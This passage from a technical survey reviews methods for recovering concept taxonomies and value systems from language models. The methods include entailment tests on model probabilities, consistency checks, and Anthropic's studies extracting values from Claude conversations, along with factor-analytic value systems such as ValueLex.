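Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, takes a different route and builds the table from the activations of three forward-predicting models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. For each attribute, such as "can fly", Xiong finds the direction that best separates the objects that have it from those that don't, and sets the cut-off halfway between the averages of the two groups. Each concept then gets a profile of scores, one per attribute. To test whether A falls under B, Xiong computes

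Σ φ(b) σ(a) / Σ φ(b),

where a and b are the scores of A and B on an attribute and the sums run over all attributes. The function φ gives more weight to the attributes on which B scores high, and σ converts A's score to a number between 0 and 1. The result is high when A has the attributes that are prominent in B. Exchanging A and B changes the weights, so the measure has a direction.

Xiong compared the results with WordNet, a hand-built database of English that records which terms are kinds of others. Llama's F1 for the "kind of" relation was 77.1% on animals, 68.3% on events and 69.6% on terms for mental life, where random directions scored about 50%. Mistral reached only about 61% on the two abstract subjects, events and mental life. Larger versions of Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters, improved more on the abstract subjects than on the physical ones. These figures depend on attributes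 that GPT-4o proposed and assigned to the objects, so they partly measure agreement between models.

Neither study includes moral vocabulary, and nobody appears to have published a concept lattice of values or harms recovered from a language model. The weaker results on abstract terms suggest that recovering one would be harder than for animals. The table would also need a yes or no in every cell, and people often disagree about the answer for moral concepts. Blackmail takes property when the blackmailer demands money, but not when the demand is that a colleague withdraw a complaint.

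## Entailment tests on a model's probabilities

Entailment tests that use a model's probabilities directly don't need a labeller. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. If blackmail is a kind of coercion, then "Dana blackmailed a colleague" entails "Dana coerced a colleague". A model trained on text by people who use both words correctly may assign probabilities that reflect the entailment, even without being asked about categories.

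Researchers have built two tests on this idea, and both do better than chance on ordinary language. But the direction of each test's result depends on the kind of text, so anyone who applied the tests to values without checking the direction could recover a taxonomy with the broader and narrower categories swapped.

### The trajectory method

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, treat the meaning of a text, for a given model, as the scores the model gives to everything that could follow it. The score of a continuation t after a text s is

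M(t|s) = [P(a₁|s) × P(a₂|s a₁) × … × P(a_m|s a₁ … a_{m−1})]^(1/m),

where a₁ to a_m are the tokens of t. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long continuation doesn't score lower merely because it is long. M_u stands for the whole set of scores after the text u.

To compare two texts u and v, Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations of each, called trajectories, up to 20 tokens long. They then score how likely each of the 40 is after u and after v. The distance between the texts is the average of |log M_u(t) − log M_v(t)| over the 40, where M_u(t) is the model's likelihood score for trajectory t after u. The distance is small when the same continuations are likely after both texts. Comparing only the next token works much worse, because a word such as "The" often comes next whatever the text is about. On seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for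 similarity, trajectory distances from Falcon-7B had an average correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.22 for the next token alone.

A distance has no direction, so the method adds a third set of scores, min(M_u, M_v), the lower of the two scores for each continuation. If scores could only be 0 or 1, this would be the overlap between two sets of acceptable continuations. When M_v is never higher than M_u, the minimum equals M_v, and M_v is contained in M_u. Real scores never fit this condition exactly, so Liu and colleagues measure which of the two is closer to the minimum and treat that one as contained in the other.

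Testing single words takes a different procedure, because a model that only predicts forward can't sample the text that comes before a word. Liu and colleagues took up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs containing each word, inserted the two words in turn, and had the model score the results. The contained word should be the narrower one. Here are invented scores for three contexts, further apart than real ones would be, since changing one word barely alters the average over a long paragraph:

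| Context | Coercion | Blackmail | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She accused him of ___" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| "The contract was void because of ___" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "The regime stayed in power through ___" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The minimum equals the scores for "blackmail", so its distance from them is 0. Its distance from the scores for "coercion" is about 0.79, the average of ln(0.30/0.28), ln(0.20/0.05) and ln(0.25/0.10). "Blackmail" is therefore the narrower word.

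If both distances use the same contexts, the word with the lower average log score always comes out as the narrower one. In any context where one word scores higher, the gap counts towards that word's distance from the minimum, so subtracting one distance from the other leaves the difference between the two averages, which are −1.40 and −2.19 here. Relying on averages is a weakness because common words tend to score well in almost every context. If "theft" scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.28, the test would classify both blackmail and coercion as kinds of theft. Frequency affects the direction here much as it does in the subsumption rule. The test also can't return "neither", so it is only suitable for pairs already known to be related.

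### Opposite directions for words and sentences

For sentences, Liu and colleagues reverse the direction of containment. If u entails v, they expect the scores after u to contain the scores after v, so the more specific sentence, u, has the larger set of continuations.

Their explanation starts from what follows logically from each sentence. Anything that follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking", but not the reverse, so the more specific sentence has more consequences. Many continuations, such as "Therefore, I can't sleep", are consequences of what came before, and these fit after both sentences. But a continuation that isn't a consequence, such as "The dog's name is Spot", can fit after the general sentence and conflict with the one about Cody. The argument holds only if consequences are common enough among continuations to outweigh such cases.

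For words, the test is whether one can replace the other. "The dog is barking" stays true if "animal" replaces "dog", so in sentences like this the broader word fits wherever the narrower one does. Universal statements such as "Any dog is an animal" reverse this, as they did in Lo and colleagues' artificial texts. Liu and colleagues infer from their results that their paragraphs contain more references to particular things than universal statements, but the balance could differ in moral writing.

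### Results on WordNet and sentence pairs

Liu and colleagues tested the word version on 166 pairs from 14 WordNet chains, such as puppy, dog, canine, carnivore, predator, animal, organism. Accuracy was 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, depending on the model. For sentences, they took the entailing pairs from SNLI, a collection in which people had judged whether one sentence entails another, and tried to recover which sentence entailed which. They reported a margin of 15.7% over guessing and 9.3% over a baseline that compares how likely each sentence is to follow the other. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

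The recovered word orderings almost never contained a cycle, such as dog below canine, canine below animal and animal below dog, even though the method compares each pair separately. The lack of cycles is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it appears. If every comparison used the same contexts, the method would rank words by average log score, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Because the contexts change from pair to pair, cycles are possible, but they would probably be uncommon whatever the model had learned about categories.

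### A formula derived from speakers who avoid redundancy

The other test, from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), starts with imaginary speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said x still believes it, so they could repeat it. On average, speakers are as likely to say y next as to repeat x only if everyone who believes x also believes y. So x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x and then y.

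Actual speakers try to be informative, so Merrill and colleagues then assume that the probability of saying y after x grows with the information y adds and shrinks with its cost, such as its length:

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here w is what the speaker believes, I is the information y adds, c is the cost, and α sets how much information matters. They call these speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation in similar terms. For text by such speakers, they prove that x entails y exactly when

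p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side shows how likely the speaker is to go on to y after x, relative to stopping. If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, just as it adds nothing after itself, and only its cost remains on both sides.

Suppose x is "Dana blackmailed a colleague" and y is "Dana coerced a colleague". After x, a model gives y a probability of 0.0002 and the end of the text 0.02. After y, it gives a repetition of y 0.0003 and the end of the text 0.03. Both ratios are 0.01, so x entails y. Had y added something new after x, the left ratio would have been higher. The usual form of the test takes logarithms and subtracts:

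log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

In theory, this score is 0 for an entailment and higher otherwise, though it can also be close to 0 when y nearly contradicts x.

Merrill and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world. A simple model trained on simulated Gricean text gave scores much closer to 0 for entailing pairs than for other pairs. They were less optimistic about natural language, where estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. Neural models can estimate the probabilities of texts that nobody has written, but the formula depends on p(yy), the probability that a sentence is immediately repeated. People repeat sentences so rarely that training does little to help a model estimate it well.

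### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to the smallest and largest models in six families (GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat). They used four large sets of sentence pairs built by crowd workers (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI) and five synthetic sets, each covering one grammatical construction. They measured how often a randomly chosen entailing pair scored higher than a randomly chosen non-entailing pair. Random scoring would give 50%.

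The test separated the pairs well above chance on all four large sets, but only after Merrill and colleagues reversed its sign. Entailed sentences had higher scores than the others, although the theory predicts lower ones. The results were similar without contradictions, so contradictions didn't cause the reversal. The reversal was generally stronger in models that predicted text better. The researchers also used a regression to choose the weights of the four log probabilities. The signs of these weights broadly matched the reversed formula, but the two terms that begin with y had smaller weights.

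The synthetic sets did not all follow this pattern:

| Construction | Example of an entailment | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" | Original |
| Numbers | "At least two of the crops failed" entails "At least one of the crops failed" | Mostly original |
| Quantifiers | "All of the crops failed" entails "Some of the crops failed" | Reversed |
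| Passives | "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" | Reversed |
| Datives | "Liam baked Noah a cake" entails "Liam baked a cake" | Reversed |

The most likely reason for the reversal is that people are much more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After they checked the results by hand, these made up between 0.24% of sentences (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (one of the news collections). They roughly estimate that Gricean speakers would produce fewer than 0.005%. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer calling the oysters disappointing after listing what was wrong with them.

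Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, then stating x several times before y should remove the need for redundancy and restore the original sign. But with five repetitions, the reversed test worked slightly better than before. Padding the text with blank spaces also improved it, so the gain may have come from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

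Merrill and colleagues favour an account based on explanation. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so stating the conclusion takes less effort, even when it adds no information. If this effect is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely than others. The account might also explain the exception for connectives, because "I saw James" doesn't prepare a listener to hear about Olivia. But it doesn't yet predict which constructions will reverse, and errors in the models' probability estimates could also be responsible.

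### Calibration on known pairs

The sign of either test therefore has to be determined from pairs whose relation is already known, and those pairs should resemble the ones of interest. Moral and legal arguments often end by classifying an act ("He threatened to publish the photographs. That is blackmail."), which would favour the reversed sign, but this is an untested guess.

A reasonable calibration set for harms would use terms whose relation few people dispute, such as perjury and lying, in the same sentence frames as the disputed terms. It should include pairs in which the narrower term is the more common one. "Murder" is narrower than "homicide" but more frequent in everyday English, so a test that only ranks words by frequency would get that pair wrong. The set should also include unrelated pairs, to show how the test behaves when neither term covers the other.

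Some of the known pairs should be held out when choosing the sign, then used to estimate the test's accuracy. If the test gets 66 of 100 held-out pairs right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is about 56% to 75%. At 66% accuracy, about 14 links in a 40-link taxonomy would be reversed. That is accurate enough to show that a model has learned something about a hierarchy, but not to determine where a single concept such as blackmail sits in it.

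### Direct questions and consistency checks

Asking the model is simpler, and it recovers the stated taxonomy. A researcher asks "Is every case of blackmail a case of coercion?" and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A single answer isn't worth much, since some models say yes too readily. Several related questions can expose this:

| Check | Question | Answer if blackmail is a kind of coercion |
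|---|---|---|
| Direct | Is every case of blackmail a case of coercion? | Yes |
| Reversal | Is every case of coercion a case of blackmail? | No |
| Exception | Can something be blackmail without being coercion? | No |
| Contrapositive | If an act isn't coercion, does it follow that it isn't blackmail? | Yes |
| Transitivity | Is every case of blackmail a violation of autonomy? | Yes, if the model says that every case of coercion is one |
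| Unrelated term | Is every case of blackmail a case of arson? | No |

Including the word "every" in the question can change a model's answer. Under the Theft Act, blackmail consists in making the demand, so the offence can be complete even if the victim ignores it. A careful model could therefore call blackmail a kind of coercion but deny that every case is coercion, because a victim who ignores the demand hasn't been forced to do anything. Asking the model for an example of an exception helps to distinguish such an answer from a mistake.

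Reversal and negative questions matter because models can score very well on tests that leave them out. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model got all 2,053 questions about transitive chains right but all 4,957 questions that required it to detect a contradiction wrong. The study covered 18 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and twelve of them recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) swapped the two words in each pair and found an accuracy gap of 0.24 even in Llama 3.1. That study used probes on activations, which suggests that the imbalance isn't confined to how models answer questions.

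A test with too many negative questions gives a high score to a model that always answers no. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models on broader terms with 2,040 questions whose answer was yes and 14,863 whose answer was no. Always answering no would get 88% of them right, so results need to be reported separately for the two kinds of question.

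Failures of transitivity are easy to find in older models. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites the question-answering system Macaw, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. The strictest way to score such chains is hierarchical consistency, which counts a chain only if the model answers every question along it correctly. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) applies this measure to chains of broader terms. If errors are independent, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly would pass only 36% of 20-question chains. A low score can therefore reflect scattered errors as well as a muddled taxonomy.

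A model can also pass a transitivity check without making the inference being tested. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines how models tend to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. A model might accept that all blackmail violates autonomy because the claim is plausible, without inferring it from the premises that blackmail is coercion and that coercion violates autonomy.

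Results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the subject area. In *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) asked eight models, GPT-3.5 and seven open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, whether one verb entails another. One prompt used the word "entails", another replaced it with a definition, and a third asked about the contrapositive. Accuracy varied sharply with the wording, and no model solved the task completely. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) had models identify subclass relations in existing formal classifications. The score was 0.642 for a vocabulary of people and their connections but 0.218 for one about music. Good results on animals or furniture are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on harms.

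### Inheritance of invented properties

Using an invented property avoids the problem of believable conclusions, because the model can't have learned from its training text which acts have that property. For example, a researcher states that every act of coercion is "morvish" and measures how much this raises the probability that the model calls blackmail morvish.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested inferences of this kind from broad categories to narrower ones, such as from birds to sparrows. Models extended a new property most readily when the two terms were both taxonomically related and highly similar. An entailment test therefore needs to control for similarity. If calling bribery morvish leads the model to treat blackmail as morvish to the same degree, it may be responding to the resemblance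 between the terms.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, looked at how a property spreads between members of the same category. They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree by giving related entities the same properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. No sentence named a category. Some of the sentences gave a single entity a new property that none of the others had. Sobotka and colleagues measured

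log p(new property | sibling) − average log p(control property | sibling),

where the sibling belongs to the same lowest-level category as the entity with the new property, and each control property belongs to an entity outside that category. The difference was positive, so properties spread more within a category than across categories. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, it disappeared. A model can evidently pick up a taxonomy that nobody stated from the properties that things share, which is how it would have to learn most of its moral categories.

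Two of their other findings affect how to run such a test on values. When trained on the same amount of new text, larger models showed a weaker effect, possibly because they memorised the individual facts instead of generalising. A small effect after training on new facts therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the category. The models also followed the prompt when it implied a different grouping from the one learned in training, so a prompt that lists blackmail alongside fraud and forgery could create the classification that the researcher then records.

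### Disagreement between answers and probabilities

A model's stated answers and its probabilities can conflict even for simple nouns. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" with the answer to "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" For Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the two measures was 0.76 over all pairs of terms. Much of that correlation came from the difference between true and false pairs, and among the true pairs alone it was 0.55.

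The model's yes/no answers and its continuation probabilities disagreed in both directions. It agreed that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability as a continuation, presumably because "dog" is the more natural answer. Its most likely continuation for "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points to word frequency as one source of such gaps. Its analysis uses a second prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. For blackmail, that prompt could be "Name something blackmail is not a kind of". If a word is about as likely in reply to this prompt as to the positive version, it is probably just a common word.

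Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the model to rank its yes-or-no answers in the same order as its continuations. The correlation rose to 0.94, but the answers became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones (from 97.0 to 93.5, where 50 is chance). Such training may be useful for building a more consistent model, but it is unsuitable for studying an existing one because it changes the taxonomy the researcher wants to recover.

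Larger models show a similar gap on other tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, comparing the probabilities each model gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with its answers about which was grammatical. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. If the same holds for moral categories, asking a model how it classifies blackmail gives no special access to the classification it uses in other text.

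### Moral and harm terms

Nobody appears to have published a "kind of" or entailment test on moral or harm terms, using either probabilities or direct questions. Among the closest studies, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checked whether models' choices between moral principles are transitive. On the most severe violations, Llama 4's choices were not transitive, while those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini met at least a weak standard of transitivity. This tests how models order principles by priority, and a model can put liberty before loyalty without treating either as a kind of the other.

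*CRADLE Bench* (2025) comes closer to the question, though it tests labelling. Its clinicians use the label "child abuse" only for abuse by adults, but GPT and Claude models also applied it when one child harassed another. A direct question with a reversal would show whether this broader definition also appears in the models' answers or only in their labels.

Moral terms are also harder to test than nouns such as "poodle" because models may not give a yes or no. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) found that models often replied that it depends on the context when asked whether acts were moral, and used worked examples in the prompt to get definite answers. But "it depends" may be the correct reply to a question about categories. Forcing a yes or no would then produce a tidier taxonomy than the model's answers support, so a test on values should record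 "it depends" as a third outcome.

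## Value taxonomies built from what models write

An entailment test needs a list of concepts to start from. Several studies of values start without one and instead collect values from models' own text, either by having a second model name the values in it or by asking the models directly, and then look for groups. Each study ends with three to five broad categories or axes, but the studies use different criteria for grouping values, so their results answer different questions.

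### Extracting values from Claude's conversations

The largest value taxonomy of this kind comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgment each conversation called for on a four-level scale. Asking for the capital of France is level 1, asking for help with a faulty function is level 2, planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, and asking whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The team kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

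The paper defines a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reaches its response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and, without a preset list, named the values that the assistant's messages expressed, in one to four words each, or wrote "none". It was prompted to look for places where the assistant supported the user's values, promoted values through its own choices, raised considerations that the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role counts as "personal agency", and advice to use the job to build new skills counts as "professional growth".

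This definition is broad. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for shorter titles for a shop that sells artificial cakes, and the extracted values are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter prompt, which counted only values the assistant stated outright, returned "none" for the same conversation. Across the whole sample, the stricter prompt yielded values such as "intellectual honesty" and "harm prevention", while the most common values under the broader prompt were professional ones that Claude seldom mentions.

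The generous prompt produced 3,307 distinct values, with an average of 4.0 per conversation. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% (about 120 conversations). In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues give "filial piety" and "architectural clarity" as examples of rare values.

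### From 3,307 values to five domains

To turn the list into a hierarchy, Huang and colleagues repeated four steps at each level:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, processes each label. A clustering algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into neighbourhoods.
2. The procedure proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, and Claude 3.5 Haiku removes duplicates.
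3. Each label goes to the category that suits it best. The order of the options is random, so that a category gains nothing from coming first.
4. Each category gets a new name and description to match what it now contains.

The researchers decided in advance that the taxonomy would have four levels, with five categories at the top. A formula then set the target size of each level at (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115, times the size of the one below, which gives roughly 380, 44 and 5 categories above the bottom level. The published taxonomy has 266, 26 and 5, presumably because removing duplicates shrank the middle levels. Finally, the researchers read every category and rewrote unclear or wrong names.

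| Domain | Share of all value expressions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic, analytical rigour |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

Some values in this taxonomy are kinds of the category that contains them, while others are only related to it. "Autonomy" contains patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy, which are all kinds of autonomy, but it also contains anti-authoritarianism, which is a related attitude. "Empathy and understanding" contains forgiveness, although a person can forgive a debt without empathy for the debtor.

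A bigger problem is that the tree groups values whose labels have similar meanings according to the embedding model and Haiku, regardless of how Claude used those values in conversation. If Claude had always treated honesty and kindness as alternatives, or always expressed them together, the tree would look the same. The hierarchy therefore mostly describes how other models relate the words, although the vocabulary and the percentages do describe Claude's conversations.

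Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For each conversation, they thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the model's list covered them and whether the model's reasoning read too much or too little into the text. The lists passed in 98.8% of cases, or 79 of the 80. This shows that the labels are reasonable, but reviewers shown one plausible list might well have accepted another. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other, and they checked only the labels, not the tree.

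The reviewers also found it hard to tell whether some values were Claude's or the user's. When Claude writes a prayer for someone, "religious devotion" shapes the text and so fits the definition of a value, but it's doubtful that the value is Claude's. The same doubt applies more widely, because when a user expressed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude expressed the identical value about 20% of the time. A taxonomy based on which values occur together would therefore partly reflect the values that users express.

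### Four axes of co-expression

A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, does use co-occurrence and tries to remove the users' influence. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, so each combination of model and language has about 5,000. For every conversation, a Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and the researchers controlled for all three statistically. They then compressed the remaining variation into four axes:

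| Axis | Values near one end | Values near the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, transparency | Results orientation, optimization |

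The four axes capture 15% of the variation. This is the variation that remains after the controls, according to *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, The Decoder's news report on the study.

Each conversation can be pictured as a row of 339 numbers, one per value, from which the researchers have subtracted whatever the task, topic and user would predict. The total variation is the sum of the variances of the 339 columns. An axis is a weighted combination of columns, chosen so that conversations differ along it as much as possible. If all the values varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture about 4/339 of the total, or 1.2%. The four axes here capture 15%, far more than that, so some values do rise and fall together. But they miss the other 85%, so two conversations at the same point on all four axes can express quite different values. Some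 of that 85% is probably noise, since present-or-absent labels for rare values are bound to be erratic. The rest could include many smaller patterns that four axes can't represent.

The axes also give little evidence about which values are kinds of others. Correlation, like lift, is symmetric, so it can't show whether warmth or encouragement is the broader term. Two kinds of the same value can also lie at opposite ends of an axis. For example, accuracy and encouragement could both be kinds of helpfulness, but accuracy lies near the rigour end and encouragement near the warmth end. And a value that Claude expressed in nearly every conversation would pass the subsumption rule as the parent of almost every other value, but it would contribute almost nothing to any axis because it hardly varied.

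The two sides of an axis are less strictly opposed than their names suggest. Anthropic describes each axis as a trade-off in practice, in which more of one side usually means less of the other. The Decoder reports that deference did trade off against caution, and warmth against rigour, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

Still, the underlying table is better suited than the 2025 data to finding a hierarchy. It has a separate yes or no for every value in every conversation, which makes a labeller less likely to skip broader values. A researcher could apply the subsumption rule to all 114,582 ordered pairs of values.

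Anthropic mainly uses the axes to compare models and languages. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Claude's answers lean most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Because these comparisons place every model and language on the same four axes, they show that Claude expresses more warmth in Hindi, but not whether it groups values differently in that language. Testing that would require computing the axes separately for each language.

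### ValueLex

The lexical approach takes its method from personality psychology. Its premise, the lexical hypothesis, is that the differences people care about most end up as single words in their language. Psychologists therefore collected adjectives such as "talkative" and "outgoing" and had people rate themselves on each. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among the ratings. This work led to the "Big Five" personality traits.

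Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, applied the idea to the values of language models under the name ValueLex. Their list has 32 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Baichuan. They ran the models with different sampling settings, such as temperature, and counted each combination as a respondent, which gave them 525. Each respondent answered 15 prompts such as "Name the values that inform your responses." The answers contained 43,884 words, which Biedma and colleagues reduced to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis grouped terms that tended to occur together, k-means refined the groups by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 named them. The result has three dimensions with two subdimensions each:

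- Competence: self-competent ("accuracy", "knowledge") and user-oriented ("helpful", "informative")
- Character: social ("friendliness", "empathetic") and idealistic ("altruism", "patriotism", "freedom")
- Integrity: professional ("confidentiality", "explainability") and ethical ("unbiased", "justice")

The scheme has since become part of a benchmark, as Yao and colleagues include it among the value systems on their evaluation platform.

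Biedma and colleagues conclude that language models have a structured but non-human value system. Their prompts may partly explain this result. In eight of the 15, they asked the model to answer as a language model, which makes words such as "explainability" more likely than words such as "family". Training also matters. When the researchers analysed only pretrained models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, they found four dimensions close to Schwartz's two oppositions. A pretrained Llama listed family, happiness, work, money and faith, while a Baichuan chat model listed respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency. The competence–character–integrity scheme therefore seems to be a stated taxonomy, in the sense used earlier, that describes how assistants have learned to present themselves.

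Whether two words appear in the same list is also an odd measure of how related they are. A model that has listed "fairness" as one of its values has some reason to leave out "justice", since it adds little. Near-synonyms could then appear together less often than unrelated words, and the later step that groups words by meaning would have to correct for this.

### The generative psycho-lexical approach

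Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, use a four-part procedure to infer models' values from the advice the models give. They object to asking models about their values directly, because self-reports are biased towards answers that sound good.

To build a vocabulary, they had a model called Kaleido name the values behind text from four existing collections of model output. This gave 1,183 distinct values. They then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent of any two that overlapped heavily in meaning, which left 123 values.

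To vary the respondents, they paired each of 33 models, from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to GPT-4o, with each of 21 instructions, for a total of 693 respondents. One instruction is neutral. The others tell the model to answer as an assistant that desires something, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules. These instructions come from *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values*, which gave a standard questionnaire to six models and found that ordinary prompting doesn't produce a population of human-like personas.

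To measure the subjects, the researchers wrote one question for each of the 123 values, usually a dilemma that a user wants advice on. Every subject answered all the questions, and a model called ValueLlama scored the answers for every value.

To find the structure, they applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to the correlations between values across the 693 subjects. They kept five factors:

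| Factor | Highest loadings | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798 | 0.919 |
| Rule-following | Realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 |
| Self-competence | Confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 0.722 |

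A loading is essentially the correlation between a value and a factor, and its square is the share of the value's variance that the factor accounts for. That share is 79% for equity and 21% for proactivity. Loadings can be negative, as with stability on risk-taking (−0.701). Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency and is high when the values in a factor rise and fall together. It also tends to rise with the number of values, so the scores for social responsibility (43 values) and rationality (four) aren't directly comparable.

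The full list of loadings shows why the values in a factor aren't necessarily subtypes of it. The value "rule-following" has a loading of only 0.445 on the factor named after it, well below realism. Honesty and accuracy fall under social responsibility rather than rationality because subjects who scored high on equity and empathy also tended to score high on honesty and accuracy. That correlation doesn't make accuracy a kind of social responsibility. The factors also look more distinct than they are in the data, because Ye and colleagues removed some values to get clear loadings, and only 92 of the 123 appear in the final system. This step tends to remove values that belong equally to two factors, though in a taxonomy they would be legitimate concepts with two parents.

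The instructions strongly affect what the analysis can find. Nineteen of the 21 instructions describe the values in Schwartz's revised theory, so about 90% of the subjects are models playing a role that the theory defines. A model told to desire an exciting life will presumably give bolder advice and give less weight to stability, and that alone could produce much of the risk-taking factor. When a model adopts one value, the other changes in its answers are good evidence of which values it associates with each other. But this is evidence about role-play, and a different set of roles might produce different factors.

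### The circular arrangement and the figure of 0.87

Ye and colleagues also tested whether their five factors form a circle, as Schwartz's values do. They used a statistical model developed by Michael Browne, which places factors on a circle so that the correlation between two factors falls as the distance between them grows. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, and the fitted circle has risk-taking opposite rule-following. Ye and colleagues take this as confirmation of a circular structure, but the evidence is weak because five factors have only ten correlations among them. The model has to estimate four positions relative to the fifth, along with other quantities, so the test was unlikely to rule out a circle.

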